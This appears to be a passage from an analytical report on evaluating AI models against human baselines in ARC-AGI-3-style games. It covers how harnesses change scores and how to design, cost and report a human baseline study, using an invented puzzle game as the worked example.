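The Foundation argues that models can read the frames well enough and are held back by something else. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University that let it examine its history with Python code. On bp35 it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The Foundation also concluded that a harness engineered around known games doesn't carry over to others.

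The first conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The tr87 result proves that the numbers contain enough information for a model to win, but it doesn't show that reading the grid directly is easy, because a model with Python can use a program to find the shapes. The two zeros on bp35 could have any cause.

Banwait's paper argues that perception, not planning, is the main limit. Its most striking evidence comes from the first level of ls20, which takes people about 10 actions. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same level in four forms:

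| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| Grid of numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| Picture | 12 to 24 |
| Picture and a description of the layout | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run Python | 6 |

This was a single trial on a single tutorial level, as Banwait says, so it can show that a number grid sometimes ruins a model's play but not how often this happens.

Banwait's other experiments are weaker evidence about perception than the paper suggests. On a harder level of ls20, the model ran out of actions when it had only screenshots but won in 6 actions when it also had a briefing. The briefing explained what each object did and how the mechanics worked, which is what the player is supposed to learn. As with the Frostbite manual, the improvement shows the value of knowing the rules.

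Banwait also graded how well a model understood two games from nine different presentations of their opening screens. A text-only listing of the grid earned 3 of 28 points, a clear map of the objects 8, computed facts about the geometry 15, guesses about each object's role 20, and the guesses and the geometry together 25. The role guesses, which come from a person's knowledge of game design, scored higher on their own than every presentation that only made the screen easier to read. Banwait wrote the answer key in advance but knew which presentation was which while grading.

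The closest thing to a direct test is a pair of full runs on the 25 public games. The agent scored 59.4% without the perception briefing and 63.5% with it. This difference is small and could be chance, since there was only one run of each kind. Banwait's case also depends on a broad definition of perception failure that includes wrong beliefs about what an object does. The Foundation would call those failures to model the game. Under Banwait's definition, 72% of the agent's lost points came from perception, but that figure measures points lost on levels the agent didn't finish.

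I think working from number grids was a real handicap for the models of early 2026, though how much it hurt them varied a lot with the game and with whether they could write code. It is no longer decisive for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, which also works from number grids, completed nearly every level of the private games without code tools.

### One model, two scores

A model's memory of the game turned out to matter more than its view of the screen. The Foundation now tests leading models in two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built for it. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long histories. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores at every reasoning setting:

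| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two numbers people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in their columns. The adapter also cut tokens by 49% on the games Astra solved in both harnesses.

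Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, takes the gap between Astra's scores in the adapter and the Standard harness as a reason to distrust the higher one. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. Constantin also objects to a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

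OpenAI had argued the opposite in July, saying GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on the official harness because the harness discarded the model's reasoning. In the game cd82, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six levels in OpenAI's harness. ARC Prize replied at the time that it used no provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute centered on whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models that lacked some features.

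Astra's score depended on both its own ability and a harness that didn't discard its work. If the harness had supplied the skill, it should have raised other models' scores equally, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features.

OpenAI's explanation also doesn't easily account for the "none" row. If that setting does what its name implies, there was little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter added 61.5 points. Most of that gain presumably came from keeping the record of the game.

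The newest models show the same gap. The scores come from Faisal's report, except the higher one for Claude Fable 5.2, which is from ARC Prize's own list and presumably comes from an adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

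Fable leads in one column and Astra in the other, so which model ranks higher depends on the harness. ARC Prize holds that the Standard harness shows how models compare under one minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model plays with the memory its developer designed for it.

The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people. Participants at the testing center remembered the last few screens and their reasons for each key press without taking notes. Under the Standard harness, the model must decide at every move what to note before it loses the rest, which the Foundation never required of people. However, the adapter also lets the model reread an exact record of earlier moves until compaction shortens it, while people had no scratchpad. Some of them would surely have played better with one, and perhaps with a few saved screenshots.

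A code interpreter is a bigger departure, as PRO-LONG showed when its agents built simulators. Neither of the Foundation's harnesses supplies an interpreter, but the Foundation notes that a company's system could be running its own tools behind the interface, where outsiders can't see them.

### Experiments that would separate prior knowledge from learning

The masking and manual experiments fit together into one design, and it would work for people and models alike. Each side plays a game with familiar pictures, the same game with plain blocks, and the block version again after reading the rules. Different people play each version, and the model starts each time with an empty memory. With invented action counts, the results might look like this:

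| | Familiar pictures | Plain blocks | Plain blocks, rules explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 90 | 20 |
| Model | 30 | 35 | 20 |

Subtracting the actions needed for execution, shown in the last column, leaves the actions used for exploration. People used 20 with pictures and 70 with blocks, so the pictures saved them 50 actions. The model used 10 and 15, so the pictures saved it only 5. A test with only familiar pictures would have put the model ahead by 25% and hidden most of the difference in how people and the model found the rules.

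The model's 15 actions might still reflect practice on abstract games. Researchers could test this with an open-weight model by training one copy on similar games, leaving another unchanged, and testing both on new games. The difference in performance would show how much the training helped. They could run a similar test with people by letting half of the participants play ten other games of the same type first. For closed models, researchers could write games that break the usual conventions, for example with a bar at the edge that fills up as the player does well. Players who rely on habit should slow down on those games, as Dubey and colleagues' players did with the misleading pictures.

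Settling the perception dispute requires a simpler experiment than either side has run. The same model would play many private games from number grids and from plain pictures, several times in each format, with no added guesses about what the objects are for. Giving some human participants a notepad would show how much the lack of one matters. Researchers can separate what a model learns during the test from what it knew beforehand by comparing its results with and without a memory of earlier attempts, as Li and colleagues did with their text games.

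None of these experiments can remove all of people's prior knowledge. Dubey and colleagues tried to get close with a version of their game that hid all the visual clues, reversed gravity and reassigned the keys at random. Although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times, they could hardly finish this one.

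## How to build a baseline and what to report

Researchers can choose whom to test, what to tell the players, how long to let them practice and what to record, although they can't give a person and a model the same prior experience. Suppose, for example, that a team wants a human baseline for an invented puzzle game, *Sluice*. The player sees a wordless grid of channels, gates and basins, and has to get colored water into the right basins by pressing arrow keys and clicking on gates. Players aren't told that water runs toward darker cells, that a gate jams after three uses, or that two colors cancel out where they meet. The game has six levels, and a generator can produce any number of new layouts with the same rules.

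### The claim to test

The team should write down its claim before anything else, because the claim decides whom to recruit and which human result to use.

| The model learns *Sluice* as fast as... | Whom to recruit | Human result to use |
|---|---|---|
| a typical newcomer | A cross-section of adults who have never seen the game | Median of everyone who started |
| a capable newcomer | The same kind of sample, but larger | A percentile chosen in advance, such as the edge of the fastest tenth |
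| a trained specialist | People with stated qualifications and time to prepare | Median of the specialists |

For a typical newcomer, the representative sample of adults that *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes is the natural choice.

A fixed percentile is a better standard for a capable newcomer than the best score in a panel, because the best score tends to rise with the number of people tested. However, estimating a high percentile takes a large panel. In a panel of ten, there is a 35% chance that nobody belongs to the fastest tenth of the population, and it takes 29 people to bring that chance below 5%.

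The team has to say who counts as a specialist. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, recruited biologists with a Ph.D. or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning, and two years of Python. The researchers checked their résumés. *Sluice* is a new game, so it has no specialists, and designers of puzzle games would come closest. People who had practiced *Sluice* for a month would set a standard for skill but not for learning speed.

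Suppose the team chooses the typical newcomer and plans to test 40 adults.

### Screening and pay

The team should exclude anyone who has seen the game. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) also advise against testing members of the research team, who have their own ideas about how to do the task. In their own study, which they use as a worked example, they excluded anyone who had taken part in the laboratory's earlier tasks.

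The team should keep people who play a lot of puzzle games in the sample, because a typical group of adults includes some. It can use a short questionnaire to ask how many hours a week people play and whether they can program, and then report the keen players' results separately.

Screening participants for ability would change whom the baseline describes. Liu and colleagues gave each participant in their think-aloud study ten minutes to beat a practice game and excluded those who failed. Participants who gave up on a later game could not play the remaining ones, and the researchers analyzed only completed games. These filters suited a study of how successful players think, but a baseline that used them would describe capable newcomers. For *Sluice*, the check should cover only the controls, so that it removes people with a broken mouse and keeps people who learn slowly.

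Pay should reward whatever the score measures and give everyone a reason to keep trying. ARC Prize's bonus for solving games did not reward what its score measured. *Sluice* players could earn $20 an hour plus up to $1 per run, with more for using fewer actions, regardless of how other players did. Cowley and colleagues set their rate of about $15 an hour based on how long pilot participants took. A five-person pilot would do the same for *Sluice* and would also reveal confusing instructions.

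Online participants might ask an AI model for help. *ABC-Bench* forbade this, then checked screenshots of people's work and compared their submissions with answers from AI models.

### Instructions and the first run

People and the model should read the same text, including the description of how the score works. Han and colleagues told their agent to finish each ARC-AGI-3 game in as few actions as possible, but the people who set the baseline had a prompt that mentioned only winning. The agent used 57.4% fewer actions, and some of that gap could come from the difference in instructions.

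The think-aloud study suggests that the setup can change a baseline considerably. Liu and colleagues told participants that a detailed explanation mattered more than finishing quickly, and allowed up to 60 minutes per game. The 144 completed runs averaged about 950 actions, while the official baselines for the same 25 games average 685. The figures also differ in that the first is a mean and the second comes from medians, and the longer limit let slower players finish. Still, using the think-aloud runs as the baseline would have set a much easier target for AI.

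Reading speed shouldn't affect the result. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), which tests models on tasks that keep moving, 27 people read the instructions for as long as they liked, and the clock started when they pressed a button. *Sluice* waits for the player, so nobody loses by taking time to think. If a game doesn't wait, researchers should at least report any difference in how long people and models had to think. In *Game2Player* (2026), people played in real time, while models paused the game at every step. People succeeded on 51.8% of tasks, which the paper presents as a reference for first-time play, not as the limit of human ability.

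The team also has to decide what players may use. Cowley and colleagues tested how well people and a program recognized new classes of computer-generated objects after seeing one or five examples. They showed people blurred reminders of the examples to compare learning rather than memory. In *Sluice*, people could have a notepad and a list of their past moves, since a model's harness usually keeps a record. Neither people nor models would get a code interpreter, because a computer search for routes would hide differences in learning.

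Every accepted input counts as an action, including restarts and clicks that change nothing, and restarting a level doesn't erase the earlier actions. With this rule written down, two laboratories would count the same run the same way.

### Practice and a changed version

After the first run, each person plays nine more in three blocks of three, with a break between blocks and a new layout every time. Averaging each block reduces the effect of lucky and unlucky runs.

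The results of Cowley and colleagues illustrate why a single amount of practice isn't enough.

| Accuracy | Program, five examples | People, five examples | Program, one example | People, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy objects | 92.7% | 94.6% | 54.4% | 95.8% |
| Hard objects | 79.6% | 71.9% | 36.7% | 70.4% |

On hard objects, the program scored about eight points higher than people with five examples and about 34 points lower with one. People learned about as much from one example as from five, which a study that gave only five examples would not have shown.

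New layouts prevent players from memorizing moves, but a player might still learn habits that work only with one set of shapes and controls. To test for this, the team makes two versions of *Sluice* with the same rules. One shows water and gates, and the other shows beads on tracks, with different colors and keys. Half the participants practice on the water version and then play one run of the bead version, and the other half do the reverse. For each version, the team compares the first runs of the 20 people who had no practice with the runs of the 20 people who had practiced on the other version.

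- transfer = (newcomers' actions − practiced players' actions on the changed version) ÷ (newcomers' actions − practiced players' actions on the familiar version)

Suppose newcomers need 150 actions, while players who have completed ten runs need 90 on the version they know and 105 on the changed one. Practice saved 60 actions on the familiar version and 45 on the changed one, so transfer is 45/60, or 75%. This assumes the two versions are equally hard, which researchers can check by comparing newcomers' first runs on each.

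A game in Learn2Play Bench illustrates how such a test can detect whether models transfer what they learned. In *SynergyCorp*, the player has to please a series of bosses who change at every attempt, but traits of a boss's desk reveal which actions will work. Li and colleagues compared three models on the tenth attempt, each with 30 actions. Claude Opus 5 recognized the traits from earlier attempts and scored 137. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 used an action to test each boss and scored 84 and 67, respectively. Each model played only one series, so these scores aren't enough to estimate how often each transfers what it learned.

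The model follows the same schedule, keeping its memory between runs in a series and starting each new series with none. *ABC-Bench* ran each model ten times per task, and Li and colleagues used three series per game. Ten series, five on each version, would be reasonable for *Sluice*. They would show how much one model varies between series. This differs from how much people vary from one another, so a report should give both.

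### Stopping rules and records

The team should decide when the test ends before it sees any results. Everyone plays ten runs and one changed version, because the leader after three runs may not lead after ten. A run ends when the player finishes all six levels or reaches 600 actions, or, for people, after 20 minutes. The model has the same action limit, so the team won't have to adjust the human records afterward, as Botos and colleagues did.

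People who run out of time or give up stay in the data as censored attempts, and the team uses survival analysis to estimate the median. It also publishes how many people left and when.

The log should record every action, its time, and the state of the game before and after it. For the model, it should also record the number of new input, cached input and output tokens for each call. Researchers can then report the same runs in actions, wall-clock time, tokens and money, so readers who disagree about the right unit can still use the data.

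Token counts can be incomplete. In Li and colleagues' study, 13 of 4,253 usage records for GPT-6 Astra had no usable count, so its token total is only a lower limit. They left Astra out of their cost rankings because they took its cost from a bill of $150 for 600 attempts but calculated the other models' costs from list prices. A team should check its records after the pilot, when it can still fix them.

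Saving the full state of the game also lets other researchers ask questions the team didn't think of. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, compared each move in three games with the obvious short-sighted one, such as flipping the most discs in a small version of Othello. People moved fairly steadily toward better long-term choices as they played more, while AI agents' gains were often noisy and temporary. Final scores alone could not have shown this difference. ARC Prize has released step-by-step records of its 342 human plays of the public games, so anyone can recalculate those baselines under different rules.

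### How far off a small panel can be

A person picked at random has an even chance of being faster or slower than the population median. The range from the fastest to the slowest member of a panel misses that median only if everyone falls on the same side of it. For a panel of n people:

- chance that the range contains the population median = 1 − 2 × (1/2)^n

With five people, the range from fastest to slowest has a 1 − 2/32, or 93.75%, chance of containing the population median. With two people, the chance is 50%. With ten, the range almost certainly contains the median but is also wide, so the span from the third-fastest to the eighth-fastest is more useful. That span misses the median if two or fewer of the ten people fall on one side of it, which happens in 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) of the 1,024 equally likely arrangements, or 11% of the time.

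| People | Span | Chance that it contains the population median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fastest to slowest | 50% |
| 5 | Fastest to slowest | 93.75% |
| 10 | 3rd to 8th | 89% |
| 20 | 6th to 15th | 96% |
| 40 | 14th to 27th | 96% |

These figures hold for any distribution of action counts, but they assume a random sample. The error can be larger if the panel consists of volunteers or only of people who finished.

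In the earlier example, five people completed a level in 14, 18, 26, 31 and 45 actions. The baseline is 26, so an AI that takes 26 actions scores 100%. But the population median could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 45. The AI should have scored 29% if it is 14, and the maximum if it is 45.

Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions, as ARC Prize does, enlarges errors in the human baseline, so a 1.5-fold error in the baseline becomes a 2.25-fold error in the score. Suppose the true human median is 40 actions, the panel's median is 60, and an AI takes 80. The AI should score (40 ÷ 80)², or 25%, but it gets (60 ÷ 80)², or 56%.

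Errors of this kind don't cancel out over many levels, even when baselines are too high as often as they are too low. If half the baselines are too high by a factor of 1.5 and half are too low by the same factor, an AI that always needs twice the true median scores 56% on the first half and 11% on the second, for an average of 34%. With accurate baselines, it would score 25% on every level.

How often a panel's median is wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more depends on how much people differ. If the logarithms of their action counts are normally distributed with the same spread as in the example of five people, the median would be that far off about 10% of the time with five people and about 2% of the time with ten.

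Errors in a shared baseline seldom change which of two models ranks higher on a level, since both are compared with the same number. They matter most for claims that a model has matched people, so a report should give the interval next to the score.

### What reports leave out

Researchers often publish a human score without saying how they got it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 reports that introduced benchmarks in which a model answers questions about pictures. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, 28 didn't give the number of participants, only one stated a time limit for them, and only one gave the screen resolution.

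Kang and colleagues then measured how much the missing details matter. They showed 960 pictures with questions to 153 people under four conditions. When people saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted, they got 81.0%. In one benchmark, the gap between conditions reached 24 points. Of the 20 models they tested, 13 beat people in the 80-millisecond condition, and 6 beat people who read the question first and had unlimited time.

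The audit covers picture questions, not learning. A study of learning has more settings that can affect the human result, such as breaks, notes, restarts and the number of attempts, so missing details are likely to be at least as serious a problem there.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, sets out what an AI developer should report about a human baseline.

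| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, and how long a typical question took them |

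A developer without a human baseline has to explain why one would be infeasible or uninformative, and give another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the baseline will be too low if participants aren't trying, which could make a model look more dangerous than it is.

Their list is a good start for a learning study, but a reader would also need to know about earlier experience with similar tasks, the amount of practice, the stopping rule and the attempts that people didn't finish. With invented results, the team's statement for *Sluice* could read:

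> We tested 40 adults online, chosen to match the national population in age, sex and education. None had seen the game, and six played puzzle games for more than five hours a week. They had a notepad but no code or AI tools, and earned $30 plus up to $11 for using fewer actions. On the first run, 31 finished all six levels within 600 actions and 20 minutes. Counting the nine who did not finish, the median was 150 actions (96% interval: 128 to 190). The model had the same instructions and action limit, kept a full record of earlier runs, and played ten separate series. All results are for game version 1.2.

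The version number is there because baselines change. In the release that switched the baseline from the second-best player to the median, ARC Prize also listed new versions of 15 of its 25 public games. Scores from before and after that release aren't directly comparable.

### What the study costs and what to cut

Each person needs about 90 minutes: 15 for the instructions and controls, 10 for the first run, 45 for the next nine runs, 7 for the changed version, and 13 for breaks. That is 60 hours for 40 people. Paying them $30 each plus an average bonus of $6 costs $1,440, and the five pilot participants add $180. These totals exclude recruitment platform fees and the researchers' time. At a testing center that paid ARC Prize's minimum of $115, the same 40 people would cost $4,600 before bonuses.

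Specialists cost far more. At $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used for AI researchers, 60 hours cost $7,140. Four paid hours of preparation per person would raise the total to $26,180.

The model's ten series total 110 runs. In Li and colleagues' text games, each attempt cost from under one cent to $3.09, so 110 runs would cost at most $340. GPT-6 Astra cost about $315 per ARC-AGI-3 game, and at that price 110 runs would cost about $34,650, more than 20 times the cost of the human participants.

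Reusing published data can be cheaper still, but only when people have already been tested on the task, which rules out new games. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on classic psychology experiments, calculated 24 of its 31 main human baselines from the original participants' records. It also lists where its version of each experiment differs from the original. For instance, the pictures in its version of one memory test are probably easier than the original photographs, which would make AI scores look better than they should.

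A team with less money should first cut the changed version. It takes only seven minutes per person, but it requires building and testing a second version of the game, and the new layouts already rule out memorized moves. The team could next stop matching participants to the population, as long as it limits its claim to people who sign up for online studies. If it can afford only 20 people, a 96% interval for the median runs from the sixth-fastest to the fifteenth-fastest, which is still enough for a rough comparison.

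Practice takes the most time. If the claim is only about first contact, the team can drop the nine later runs and use the time for other games. After 15 minutes of instructions, a 90-minute session has room for seven first runs, so 40 people would provide 280, enough for 14 games with 20 players each or 28 games with ten each. Learning rates in the tutoring data varied much more between skills than between students, so 28 games would probably be better for a claim about unfamiliar games in general. A claim about one game, or about improvement with practice, needs the original design.

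Keeping data from participants who gave up, giving people and AI systems the same instructions, and saving a full log add almost nothing to the cost of a study, so a small budget is no reason to skip them.
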